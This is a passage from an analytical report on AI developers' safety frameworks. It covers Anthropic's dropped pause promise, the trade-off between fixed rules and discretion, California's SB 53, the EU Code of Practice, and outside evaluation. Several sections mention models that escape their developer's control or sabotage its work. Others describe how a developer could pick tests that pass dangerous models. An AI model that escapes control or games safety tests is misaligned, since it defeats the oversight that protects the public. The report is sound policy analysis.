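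Both delays also depend on the automated research threshold, so a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon triggers neither, however large Anthropic's lead. For that danger, Anthropic relies on its plan to keep its present protections. According to GovAI, it is unclear whether the company would pause if it could not carry out even the plans it has made for itself.

Anthropic later added a sentence to the appendix saying that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. In November 2026, it delayed the early training of its next model by six weeks, a step it called proactive, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Discretion lets a company be more cautious than its rules require, but outsiders can't predict when it will be.

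### Thresholds written in ignorance

Anthropic defined its early safety levels in detail and left the later ones mostly blank, expecting to fill them in as it learned more. But it found that the thresholds it had already written were hard to apply. It describes a "zone of ambiguity" around biological weapons. Its models now pass most of the quick tests, so those tests can't rule out the danger, but passing them doesn't establish it either. The company supported an extensive laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time a trial ends.

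In May 2025, Anthropic began using its stricter biological safeguards as a precaution. More than nine months later, Karnofsky said, the company still had no compelling evidence that the danger was high. He now thinks it was a mistake to expect one threshold to come early enough to prevent serious risk but late enough for the evidence to persuade governments to act. A developer may spend a long time unable to show that its model is safe or to convince anyone else that it is dangerous.

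The later safeguards were also harder to achieve than the early ones. The highest level of security should stop the most capable state attackers. Anthropic cites a RAND report that describes this level as "currently not possible" and likely to need government help. Karnofsky reports that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that, within two years, its models would have abilities that called for protection against states. He saw no way to provide that protection in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar. Anthropic could have defined the later safety levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

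Karnofsky credits the old policy with some of Anthropic's progress, and believes the company would not have made its models as resistant to misuse for biological weapons without it. The policy's effect on security was more mixed. It led staff to concentrate on protecting model weights, especially by limiting how much data could leave the company's systems, and he worries that they neglected many smaller, less exciting improvements. People following a rule can end up doing the wrong work if its writer misjudged what would matter.

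Under the old policy, finding that a model had crossed one of the later thresholds could have forced Anthropic to stop or slow down. Karnofsky says he felt enormous pressure to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove the pressure. He expects staff to write more honest reports about risk if a bad conclusion no longer has such severe consequences.

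This first-hand account of the conditions for motivated reasoning comes from someone who favoured loosening the rule. It supports his view that heavy consequences can distort a company's judgment of its own model, but it also supports the case for keeping the consequences and having someone outside the company make the judgment. Even without a duty to pause, a developer loses money if it decides a model is too dangerous to release, so version 3.0 can reduce the pressure on that judgment but not remove it.

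### How surprise and bias trade off

A calculation can compare the harm from ignorance with the harm from bias. Suppose a single number represents how strict the safeguards for a new model should be. A company writing its rule years ahead knows the average of the values this number might take, but not its actual value. The harm from a mistake is the square of the distance between the chosen strictness and the right one, so a mistake twice as large does four times the harm. Economists call this quadratic loss.

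The best fixed rule chooses the average right value. Its expected loss is σ², where σ is the standard deviation of what the company could not foresee. A company that waits can see the right value, but if self-interest always makes it too lenient by b, its loss is b². Discretion is therefore better than the fixed rule when b is smaller than σ, and worse when b is larger.

If b is 2 and σ is 3, the loss is 4 under discretion and 9 under the rule, so the company should decide later. If b is still 2 but σ is only 1, the loss is 4 under discretion and 1 under the rule. The same biased company is therefore better off with discretion in a field full of surprises and with a rule in a predictable one. Anthropic in effect argues that σ is large, and its critics mostly argue that b is large, but nobody has measured either.

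The calculation gives discretion an unfair advantage by assuming that the company sees the right answer once it has the model. Anthropic's account of biological testing suggests otherwise. If σ is 3, the variance is 9. If later evidence removes only 4 of that, a company using discretion is left with 5, plus 4 from its bias, which is no better than the fixed rule's 9. Discretion does better only if waiting removes more variance than the bias adds. Ambiguous results may also increase the bias, because they make it easier to defend the conclusion the company prefers. So the ambiguity that makes thresholds hard to write is also a reason to trust later judgment less, at least on whether a model is dangerous. Waiting may still teach a company a great deal about which safeguards are feasible or what its competitors are doing.

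Karnofsky's complaint about pressure shifts the calculation towards discretion, because a company that follows a fixed rule still has to decide whether its model has crossed the threshold. If pressure makes that decision too lenient by 2, the loss under the rule rises from σ² to σ² + 4. When σ is 1, that loss is 5, compared with 4 under discretion, so the rule does worse even in the predictable case. A rule that a company applies to itself may therefore do much less good than the basic calculation suggests.

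Squared loss also gives the same weight to being too strict as to being too lenient, which seems wrong for a catastrophe. Suppose b is 2 and σ is 2.5. With equal weights, the expected loss is 4 under discretion and 6.25 under the rule. If lenient mistakes count five times as much, the loss under discretion rises to 20, because all of its mistakes are lenient. The rule's loss rises only to 18.75 if surprises are symmetrical, because its mistakes then fall equally on both sides, so the rule becomes the better choice. A careful writer could lower the rule's loss further by making it stricter than would be right on average.

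### Whether stopping alone would help

Anthropic's argument about competitors is separate from the uncertainty about tests and safeguards, and would apply even if everyone could measure the danger perfectly. Anthropic says that its old policy aimed to keep the risk from its own models acceptable regardless of what others did, whereas society cares about the total risk from all developers. If one developer paused development to build safeguards while others carried on without them, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic said that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

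Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone" and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He denied that the company was making a U-turn. He described a future in which others went ahead while Anthropic continued without "contributing any additional risk to the ecosystem". The remarks appear in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a critical review of the policy change.

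Whether a company's model adds any risk depends on the kind of danger. A terrorist who wants help with a biological weapon needs only one capable model with poor safeguards, so if a competitor already offers one, a second may add little risk. But a model that sabotages its developer's work or escapes its developer's control adds risk regardless of what other companies are doing.

Suppose four developers each have an independent 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is about 7.8 percent. If one stops and the others don't change, it falls to about 5.9 percent. Stopping makes the world less safe only if it raises the risk from each remaining developer above about 2.7 percent, an increase of a third. That could happen if the others hurried to take the lead, or if the company that stopped would otherwise have made discoveries that made everyone's models safer.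 The figures are invented, but they show that Anthropic has to establish that stopping would make its competitors' behaviour, or the state of safety research, considerably worse, and not just that some competitors are reckless.

Karnofsky thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a competitor's pause as an opportunity. He therefore rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would gain if both held back. He also doubts that a pause would alarm governments into acting. He thinks a company that stopped and announced a danger while the evidence was still ambiguous might look deluded, help its competitors raise money, and find it harder to be taken seriously later. He adds that a company near the front has more credibility when it proposes that everyone slow down.

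He has privately written down the kinds of circumstances in which he would favour a unilateral pause, but he has very little confidence that anyone could turn them into a reliable rule, because so much depends on the politics of the moment and on which evidence people find persuasive. The list may well guide his own judgment, but outsiders can't check his decisions against it while it remains private.

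GovAI takes the competitive problem seriously and largely accepts Anthropic's reasons, but it thinks a pause would have shown credibly that Anthropic considered the risks serious, and could have prompted the collective action the company says is missing. A report in which the company admits to an unacceptable risk while defending a release is unlikely to have the same effect. GovAI also argues that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for it than it has.

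### Trust and the promise people thought they had

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic was right to announce the change before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its promise. He also says hardly anyone wanted the company to pause just because it had once said it would, if pausing no longer made sense. But he objects that people relied on the promise, and that breaking it, even for good reasons, makes it harder for anyone to trust Anthropic again and harder for developers and governments to coordinate. He now reads the company's commitments as statements of intent. He promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period even though doing so significantly harmed the company.

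People disagree about how firm the old promise was. Anthropic had always reserved the right to amend the policy, and Karnofsky says that a substantial voluntary pause, without regulation behind it, was never a core goal of the project. But when a critic said the conditions for a pause were unclear, Hubinger called them "very clear" in a reply quoted by Mowshowitz, and pointed to the commitment in bold type on the policy's second page. Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum for debate about AI risk, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to a mast, like Ulysses. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to drop it, but he wants people to hold the company responsible for having made the promise.

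Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who considers version 3.0 an improvement, said that much of the early text and many statements by staff, including some of his own, had made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they were, which he thought showed poor judgment. He also said that staff were already discussing something like the new arrangement in January 2025, more than a year before Anthropic published it.

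That delay matters because the company benefited from the promise in the meantime. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argued that Anthropic and its staff had used the commitments to answer critics, recruit people who cared about safety, and argue for voluntary measures when governments were more open to regulation. Thomas partly accepted the point about recruitment but thought a larger part was played by an earlier idea that Anthropic would not push forward the frontier of AI ability. He disputed the point about regulation because the company had wanted governments to write such commitments into law if they worked. In terms of the earlier sum, Anthropic received some of B, the benefit of people believing its promise, and changed the promise before it had to bear C, what it would lose by waiting.

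Competition was also foreseeable. The journalist Garrison Lovely wrote that Anthropic should not have made promises when it was "extremely foreseeable" that it couldn't keep them. METR's proposal of September 2023 already discussed what a cautious company should do if reckless ones raced ahead. Anthropic's first policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency caused by a reckless rival, and the second version widened the exception. In the calculation above, the only disadvantage of a fixed rule comes from what its writer could not foresee. A writer who expects competitors can make the rule depend on what they do from the beginning.

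Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that the company had misjudged how favourable the environment for policy and coordination would be by 2026. That environment was uncertain, which may explain why Anthropic hoped that governments would eventually take over the harder parts of the policy. But the uncertainty doesn't explain why staff described the commitment as firm when it depended on that hope. Ignorance of the future seems a much stronger argument for discretion over tests and safeguards, where Anthropic met problems it had not expected, than for discretion over how to respond to the race with other companies.

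Karnofsky replies that treating every loosened promise as dishonourable makes companies afraid to admit mistakes. He would like critics to ask whether a change is good without presuming it is bad. But Mowshowitz points out that fear of public anger also gave the old commitments much of their force. A promise does little to restrain companies if they can loosen it without consequences, but if the consequences are too severe, they may keep a bad rule or avoid making commitments at all.

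GovAI began with a rather negative view of version 3.0 and became more positive. It describes three choices that Anthropic had:

- keep the promise and actually pause, which would mean falling behind;
- keep the promise but use the existing exception for competitors, which would give the company a reason to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small;
- drop the promise, explain why, and offer more transparency in return.

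GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. It had already doubted that Anthropic would pause.

GovAI's objection to using the exception also applies to version 3.0. Anthropic can still justify a release partly by arguing that its models add little to the total risk, and it still has an incentive to believe this. The main new protection is that its board and the Trust must approve the release. GovAI wanted more commitments that don't depend on anyone else, such as a minimum level of staff or investment for the Roadmap's goals, or board approval for every model above a certain capability. These would have placed little burden on Anthropic and required no forecast of dangerous abilities. GovAI also worries that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the reports.

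Chris Painter of METR welcomed the emphasis on published risk reports and plans, but took the change as evidence that methods for assessing and reducing risk were falling behind the models. He worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger grows gradually and no single moment causes alarm. A binary threshold may be crude, but it forces a decision on a particular day, whereas in a series of reports each new model may look only slightly more dangerous than the last.

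### The price of an exception

OpenAI had dealt with competitors differently ten months earlier. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) kept its requirements for safeguards and added a clause on what it calls marginal risk. If another developer develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own safeguards for that kind of danger. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

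The conditions are more definite than anything in Anthropic's appendix about going ahead, and they rule out an unannounced change. But OpenAI does the confirming and judges the overall risk. The requirement to stay more protective than the competitor also depends on how protective the competitor is. If the competitor has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could weaken its own a great deal and still meet the requirement.

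Competitors can also affect OpenAI's decisions in a less visible way. When its Safety Advisory Group decides whether the safeguards for an ordinary release are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning the risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. The clause's conditions don't apply to that assessment, so OpenAI might conclude that a modest safeguard is sufficient because similar models are already available, without announcing that it has adjusted a requirement.

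Economists have studied how to design an exception that people will use only when they need it. In 1992, Susanne Lohmann analysed a government that wants low inflation but is tempted to allow more of it to increase employment. The government can appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, which works well in normal times but badly in a severe recession. Lohmann's solution was to let the government overrule the banker, but with a fixed penalty for doing so. The penalty outweighs the benefit of overruling except in a crisis. The banker knows this and, in a crisis, gives way just enough to avoid being overruled. In her model, the government therefore gets flexibility when it matters most without ever having to overrule the banker.

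The earlier calculation shows why a penalty for departing from the rule matters. Suppose the right level of strictness is 1 above or below the rule nine times in ten, with equal chances, and 6 above or below it one time in ten. Following the rule gives an expected loss of 0.9 × 1 plus 0.1 × 36, or 4.5. A company with full discretion and a bias of 2 always loses 4. Now suppose the company can depart from the rule if it accepts a penalty of 12. In ordinary cases, its bias leads it to think departing would save at most 9, so it follows the rule. In the rare cases, it thinks departing would save at least 16, so it departs and accepts the penalty. Its expected loss before the penalty is 0.9 × 1 plus 0.1 × 4, or 1.3. Even if the penalty is pure waste, it adds only 1.2 on average, for a total of 2.5, compared with 4.5 under the rule and 4 under full discretion.

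The result depends on setting the right penalty for departing from the rule. If there is no penalty, the company departs every time, and the exception becomes full discretion. If the penalty is above 64, the company never departs, even when the rule is badly wrong.

OpenAI's clause has part of this structure, because it keeps a rule and lists what OpenAI must do if it departs from that rule. The penalty for departing is mostly publicity, but nobody fixed its severity in advance, and it may be mild. Announcing that a competitor has released a dangerous model with poor safeguards would draw criticism to the competitor as well as to OpenAI, and might even improve OpenAI's reputation by comparison. METR's original exception would have carried a heavier penalty, since a company using it had to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

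Anthropic's previous policy also had an exception that carried obligations. If a competitor crossed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, but it would then acknowledge the overall level of risk and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. Version 3.0 instead lets Anthropic proceed by default, and its promises to delay apply only when it has a clear lead or when its competitors are demonstrably careful. The closest equivalent to the earlier obligations is the extra work that a Risk Report requires when the company relies on marginal risk, together with approval by the board and the Trust. These requirements may discourage a careless decision, but they are unlikely to outweigh a large commercial gain, and the board is part of the company that would benefit.

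A penalty for overriding a rule also restrains a company only if the company can't remove the rule more easily. In Lohmann's model, the government can't abolish the penalty for overruling its central banker on the day it wants to overrule them. OpenAI and Anthropic write and amend their own documents, and in February 2026 Anthropic removed its promise to pause without having used the exception it already had.

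## The case for thresholds that outsiders set or enforce

Anthropic could drop its promise to pause because it had written the promise itself and nobody outside the company could block the change. Some critics conclude that a threshold, even one fixed in advance, is still self-assessment if the developer writes it, tests for it and amends it. They want someone else, such as a regulator, a court or an independent tester, to control at least one of those steps.

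Siméon Campos, of the nonprofit SaferAI, made this kind of criticism in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023), about a month after Anthropic published its first policy. He compared the policies with ISO/IEC 31000, a general international standard for managing risk, and argued that they left out basic parts of risk management, described the situation too favorably and let companies oversell what they were doing. He thought much of the detailed work was useful but belonged inside an established framework. He also objected to the name, writing that if a company couldn't rule out a 1 percent risk of human extinction, "catastrophic scaling" might be more accurate than "responsible scaling". He proposed "Voluntary Safety Commitments" instead.

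In the approach SaferAI prefers, a developer first states how much risk it will accept, for instance less than a 1 percent chance each year of causing more than $500 million in damage. It then sets a threshold, which is the test result at which it must strengthen its safeguards, and a measurable standard for those safeguards to meet. It must also show, by modelling how the harm could occur, that the threshold and the standard together keep the risk below the stated limit. An outsider could then argue that the limit is too high, or that the threshold doesn't follow from it. If the company publishes only the threshold, the outsider has to guess how much risk the company was willing to accept.

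### How much the frameworks promise

Stelling and colleagues, who include Campos, turned this approach into 65 criteria and used them to score 12 companies' frameworks. The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas. A framework scores 0 percent on a criterion if it doesn't mention the practice, 50 percent for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100 percent for an exemplary one. A commitment worded as "we will" scores higher than one worded as "we may consider". Two researchers split the initial scoring, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency.

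Anthropic came first with 34 percent and OpenAI second with 33. Cohere, a Canadian developer, came last with 8, and the median was 18. The researchers calculated that a company would score 54 percent if it copied the best practice among the 12 on each criterion.

| Area | Median | Best existing practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Setting and measuring acceptable risk | 17% | 39% |
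| Safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The gap is widest in governance, where companies could copy risk committees and internal audits from banking or nuclear power. Even the best existing practices score only 39 percent on setting and measuring acceptable risk, perhaps because nobody has developed good methods yet. This limits what outsiders could achieve by taking over. A regulator could require an internal audit team now but would find it much harder to write a well-founded numerical threshold.

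Several of the most common gaps make thresholds hard to check. No company states its acceptable risk as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but it doesn't say what probability of such harm it would accept. No company scores above 10 percent for measurable standards on safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions). Nine of the 12 companies have no process for finding kinds of danger they haven't listed. The median score for measures against losing control of a model is 6 percent.

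Outside checks are also weak. None of the companies promises to let outside evaluators report independently and without suppression. Anthropic had committed to a third-party review about once a year, but only of whether it followed its procedures, not of whether its conclusions were right.

Two companies revised their frameworks during the study. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards, but by August it said only that it "may" give them unredacted versions of its publications. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold using the example of doubling the 2020–2024 rate of AI progress, while the next version of its framework referred to acceleration from "historical rates". The researchers found no clear justification for these changes, though they acknowledge that the companies' internal practices may not have weakened.

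The scores measure only what companies wrote, not what they did or whether their thresholds are any good. A company could score well for stating a clear threshold that it had set too high to catch a dangerous model. The study covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, so its results don't apply to version 3.0. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Because companies lose points for leaving themselves discretion, a low score partly reflects the assumption that a framework should let outsiders hold a company to account. The researchers think current frameworks are more useful for helping companies learn to manage risk.

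### What California enforces

California's *SB 53* (2025) gave these documents legal force in September 2025. It applies in full to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law itself defines the danger as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model would contribute to the harm by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control.

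Under SB 53, the developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it defines its capability thresholds, how it tests for them and what safeguards it applies. But the company chooses the wording, the proxy test and the response, and decides whether its model has reached the threshold. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), described the bill as "very light-touch" and noted that it sets no particular standards for what companies disclose.

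A company can also still amend its framework. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The state doesn't have to approve the justification, and the company doesn't have to wait before acting on the change. It could apparently loosen a threshold, release a model and explain the change a few weeks later. Even so, the law requires the kind of explanation that Stelling and colleagues could not find for the 2025 revisions.

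The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether a company has followed its framework. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A company that knowingly publishes false results therefore breaks the law. An honest but biased company breaks it only if its statement was unreasonable, and motivated reasoning usually comes with a justification that looks reasonable. The exemption covers only statements, so it doesn't protect a company that fails to do what its framework requires.

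The state relies largely on reports from companies and their employees to catch breaches. A large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results before or when it releases a new model. Staff who work on serious safety risks can report violations to the Attorney General, and the company may not retaliate against them. Earlier versions of the bill also protected contractors and required independent audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed both provisions.

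### When a fine makes a promise worth keeping

The earlier calculation compared C, the cost of keeping a promise, with L, the loss from breaking it. If there is a legal penalty, L includes the expected damage to the company's reputation, R, and the expected fine. The expected fine is F, the amount, multiplied by d, the chance that the state detects and proves the breach. Leaving aside any harm the company itself would suffer from a dangerous model, it has reason to keep its promise only if:

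C < R + d × F

The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. Suppose a company with revenue of about $500 million a year, just enough for the law to cover it, has a new model that would increase that revenue by 20 percent. Its framework requires it to install safeguards before release, which will take three months. Waiting would cost it $25 million in sales. If the state has an even chance of proving a breach, the expected fine is at most $500,000. The company has reason to wait only if breaking its promise would do more than $24.5 million of damage to its reputation.

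Legislators had reduced the maximum fine from $10 million. With a $10 million fine, the damage to reputation needed to make waiting worthwhile would have fallen to $20 million. The fine alone would have to exceed $50 million to have the same effect. A company ten times larger would lose $250 million in sales by waiting but face the same maximum fine.

All this assumes releasing the model counts as one violation. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is legally unclear what a violation is. If a court counted each of the 90 days as a separate violation, the maximum would be $90 million and the expected fine $45 million, which is more than the cost of waiting. The statute doesn't say how to count violations, so a court's decision on that could matter more than the difference between $1 million and $10 million.

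The example also probably understates the effect of the law, because lost sales are larger than lost profits and a lawsuit from the Attorney General could hurt a company's reputation far more than the same accusation from a critic. SB 53's effect may therefore come mostly from increasing R.

### Why enforcement can encourage vague promises

The main objection to laws such as SB 53, which punish a company for breaking its own promises, is that the company can protect itself by promising less. For example, a prosecutor would find it much harder to prove that a company broke a promise to apply "appropriate" safeguards than a promise not to release a model until outside testers have failed to break its safeguards for 1,000 hours.

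A larger fine makes this problem worse by giving companies more reason to word their promises vaguely. Suppose the state could prove half of all breaches of a precise promise but only one in 20 breaches of a vague one. With a $1 million fine, vague wording reduces the expected penalty from $500,000 to $50,000, and that $450,000 saving may not justify the embarrassment. With a $50 million fine, the saving is $22.5 million. Legislators who increase the fine without also regulating the wording could end up with weaker promises. Wording already matters in the dispute over whether OpenAI broke its framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model.

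Anthropic's response to the law gives the objection some support. In December 2025, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework separate from its voluntary policy. Stelling and colleagues scored the voluntary policy because it was the more comprehensive of the two. In version 3.4 of that policy, Anthropic now says it will use separate documents to meet legal requirements that exceed the policy or differ from it. It also declines to adopt the legal definition of catastrophic risk. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic will write one document for the law and another "for real" if it needs to.

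There are less cynical reasons for having two documents. The voluntary policy concerns the most severe dangers, such as threats to human survival, while SB 53 covers incidents that injure as few as 51 people. Anthropic may also feel free to write a more ambitious policy if a prosecutor can't enforce every sentence. But if only the compliance document counts as the company's framework under the law, Anthropic could break the voluntary policy's more detailed promises without breaching its legal duty to follow its framework. The ban on misleading statements might still apply, because it covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk.

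One company's choice doesn't show that the law has made frameworks vaguer in general. xAI and Google DeepMind loosened their wording before California enacted SB 53, so companies have other reasons to do this. Their revisions also weaken the case for keeping frameworks voluntary, since their promises became vaguer even without the threat of a fine.

### Europe's rules for writing a threshold

Lawmakers can respond to vague wording by regulating the wording too. The EU does some of this in the safety chapter of its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted at the European Commission's request. The chairs' statement in *AI Act Documents* calls the Code a voluntary tool for complying with the AI Act. A company that doesn't sign it must still meet its obligations under the Act.

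According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies that follow the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must divide risk into measurable tiers based on what a model can do and decide in advance which tiers are acceptable. They then compare each model with those criteria and are supposed to release it only if every systemic risk (the EU's term for the large-scale risks of the most advanced models) is acceptable. They must also send the EU's AI Office a report on the model before putting it on the market and assess their framework at least every 12 months, as the law firm BCLP explains in *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

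Under these rules, a company that writes "we will consider appropriate measures" hasn't complied with the Code. The Code also requires the company to choose its criteria before it knows how they will affect its interests, as in the experiments where subjects judged a lawsuit before learning which side they were on. CSET thinks this prevents companies from changing their tolerance for risk just before a release.

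But each company still decides how much risk is acceptable. It could set a threshold at the point where a model designs a biological weapon entirely on its own. That threshold is based on capabilities, and the company could in principle measure it and fix it early, but it would miss a model that helps a novice through the hardest steps. The Code makes such a choice easier to see and criticise. To prevent that choice, an outsider would have to set the threshold or be able to reject the company's.

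### Who designs the test

Even a strict threshold and honest reporting may not be enough if the developer designs the test. In 2011, the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow analysed how someone can influence a decision by choosing what evidence to collect, without lying about the results. Their main example was a prosecutor who must report every finding to a judge but can choose how to investigate. By choosing well, the prosecutor wins more convictions than there are guilty defendants, even though the judge knows exactly how the investigation works.

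A developer could do the same with a safety test. Suppose that 180 of 300 models are safe and 120 are dangerous, and that outsiders will accept a release if they are at least 90 percent confident that the model is safe. Without a test, they are only 60 percent confident, so they reject every model. A perfect test would pass only the 180 safe models. The developer could get more models accepted with a test that also passes one in six of the dangerous ones. This test passes 200 models, 180 of them safe, so outsiders who see a pass are 90 percent confident and accept all 200.

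The developer gets 20 extra releases, all of them dangerous, and has reported every result truthfully. The outsiders are no better off than if they had rejected everything. By accepting a 10 percent chance of danger, they have in effect decided that one dangerous release does as much harm as nine safe releases do good. If each safe release does one unit of good, the 180 safe releases do 180 units of good and the 20 dangerous ones do 180 units of harm. With a perfect test, the outsiders would have gained the full 180 units.

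A company could end up with a test like this without planning it. Its staff may choose, from several respectable tests, one that rarely causes trouble. They may also stop trying to elicit a dangerous ability after a week, even though a determined criminal would continue for months. A ban on false statements would not prevent either choice.

Outsiders can limit the damage by demanding more confidence, even if they don't design the test. If they insist on 99 percent, the developer's best test can pass only about one in 66 dangerous models, or fewer than two of the 120. But this calculation assumes they know how often a dangerous model passes. If they believe the figure is one in six when it is really one in two, they will accept 240 models, of which 60 are dangerous. They will be 90 percent confident when they should be 75 percent confident. To find out the true figure, they need access to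 the model, the test and the people who ran it, or they must run their own tests.

### Proposals for outside control

Anthropic agrees that outsiders should eventually judge developers' safety arguments. It says in its current policy that its recommendations for the industry would probably be best carried out by third parties overseeing every relevant developer. These third parties would decide which companies must argue that their systems are safe and which arguments are good enough. Anthropic suggests that in the short run, auditors and standards bodies might do this work by agreement with the companies. A rule that binds every developer would also remove much of Anthropic's reason for making its own promises depend on competitors.

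In October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had drafted and circulated in Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control, and the Commerce Department would have to make its case in federal court.

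The requirement that the risk be imminent conflicts with the purpose of capability thresholds, which should trigger safeguards before anyone is about to use the dangerous ability. A year might pass between a model gaining the ability to guide a novice through making a weapon and anyone trying to use that ability. During that year, the government might be unable to show that an attack was imminent.

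Under the draft, independent evaluators would check the companies' models and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. Companies could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Critics compared the draft unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. The journalist Shakeel Hashim objected that evaluators could certify themselves, with no licensing or standards. Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, warned that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. If he is right, a company could regain much of its control over the test by choosing the most lenient evaluator that the public would still believe. Anthropic said it would rewrite the provisions on overriding state laws because their wording was "not precise enough".

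About six weeks after the leak, Anthropic's chief executive published his own outline for legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It sets out five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes many of the details. A developer would have to assess the risks whenever it began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. Evaluators inside each company would have roughly the same access as employees and would check whether its safety practices were adequate and worked as described.

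Amodei also wants the government to be able to block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk to the public is unacceptable. The decision would have to follow a well-defined administrative process. This power is much broader than the one in the leaked draft, because the government wouldn't have to wait until the danger was imminent. He thinks most federal rules should be a minimum that states can exceed, and that following them shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits if it fails to take reasonable care.

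Liability would raise the expected cost of a careless release, possibly by far more than SB 53's fines. But a court can award damages only after the harm has happened, and a company can't pay more than it has. Liability would therefore be weakest against the largest catastrophes. Amodei and Mowshowitz both think liability is necessary but not enough.

Mowshowitz supports risk assessments but asks who will audit them and decide whether they are good enough. He doesn't see how a law could specify a report that a reluctant company couldn't easily game. Anthropic and then OpenAI voluntarily promised to embed evaluators, but he says the evaluators aren't getting the full access the companies described, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

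Lifland, who writes for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, supports Amodei's first three principles and the power to block models. He expects disputed judgments because the science of risk assessment is immature, but he prefers this to trusting companies to weigh the public interest against their own. He doubts that rules in one country can make the risk very small. He thinks that would take many years of slower development, which the US lead over China is much too short to allow without an international agreement.

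For the speed limit, Amodei suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend, during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Lifland likes the idea but thinks the period is too short. His group estimates from its model, with high uncertainty, that applying the wait to every incremental improvement from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. A waiting period is easier to check than a safety argument because outsiders only need to compare dates. Someone would still have to decide which models were "significantly" more capable, and if the companies decided, the rule would have the same weakness as their own thresholds.

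### What outsiders need to see

An outsider can be less biased than a developer and still make worse decisions because it knows less. In the earlier calculation of surprise and bias, when testing left much of the danger uncertain, a company that waited for the evidence had an expected loss of 9, of which 5 came from the remaining uncertainty and 4 from its bias. An unbiased outsider with the same evidence would have an expected loss of 5. An unbiased outsider with less evidence would still do better than the company if the missing information added less than 4 to that loss.

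Embedded evaluators could supply some of that missing information, so restrictions on their access weaken the case for letting outsiders decide. Outsiders also have biases. An agency that expects blame for a disaster but no credit for a useful model may be too strict, and one that relies on the industry for expertise may be too lenient. A bias of 2 in either direction would cancel the agency's advantage even if it saw everything the company saw.

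Lifland would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research than block models that reach a capability threshold without better safeguards. Outsiders could probably check such a limit without judging what a model can do or how thoroughly the company tested it, so the developer would have less chance to influence the result by choosing the test. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger. Two models trained with the same amount can differ greatly in what they know about biology, and a developer with better methods can reach a dangerous ability with less computing power. California already uses computing power to decide which models its law covers, and requires its Department of Technology to review that definition every year.

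## What happened when other fields fixed criteria in advance

Medical researchers, central bankers, finance ministers and commercial banks have all had to judge their own work by rules fixed in advance. Each had a stake in the result, as an AI developer does when it tests its own model. Their experience suggests that fixed criteria can restrain people who have such a stake, but that this depends heavily on who takes the measurements and who can act when someone departs from the rule.

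### Naming the main outcome before a trial

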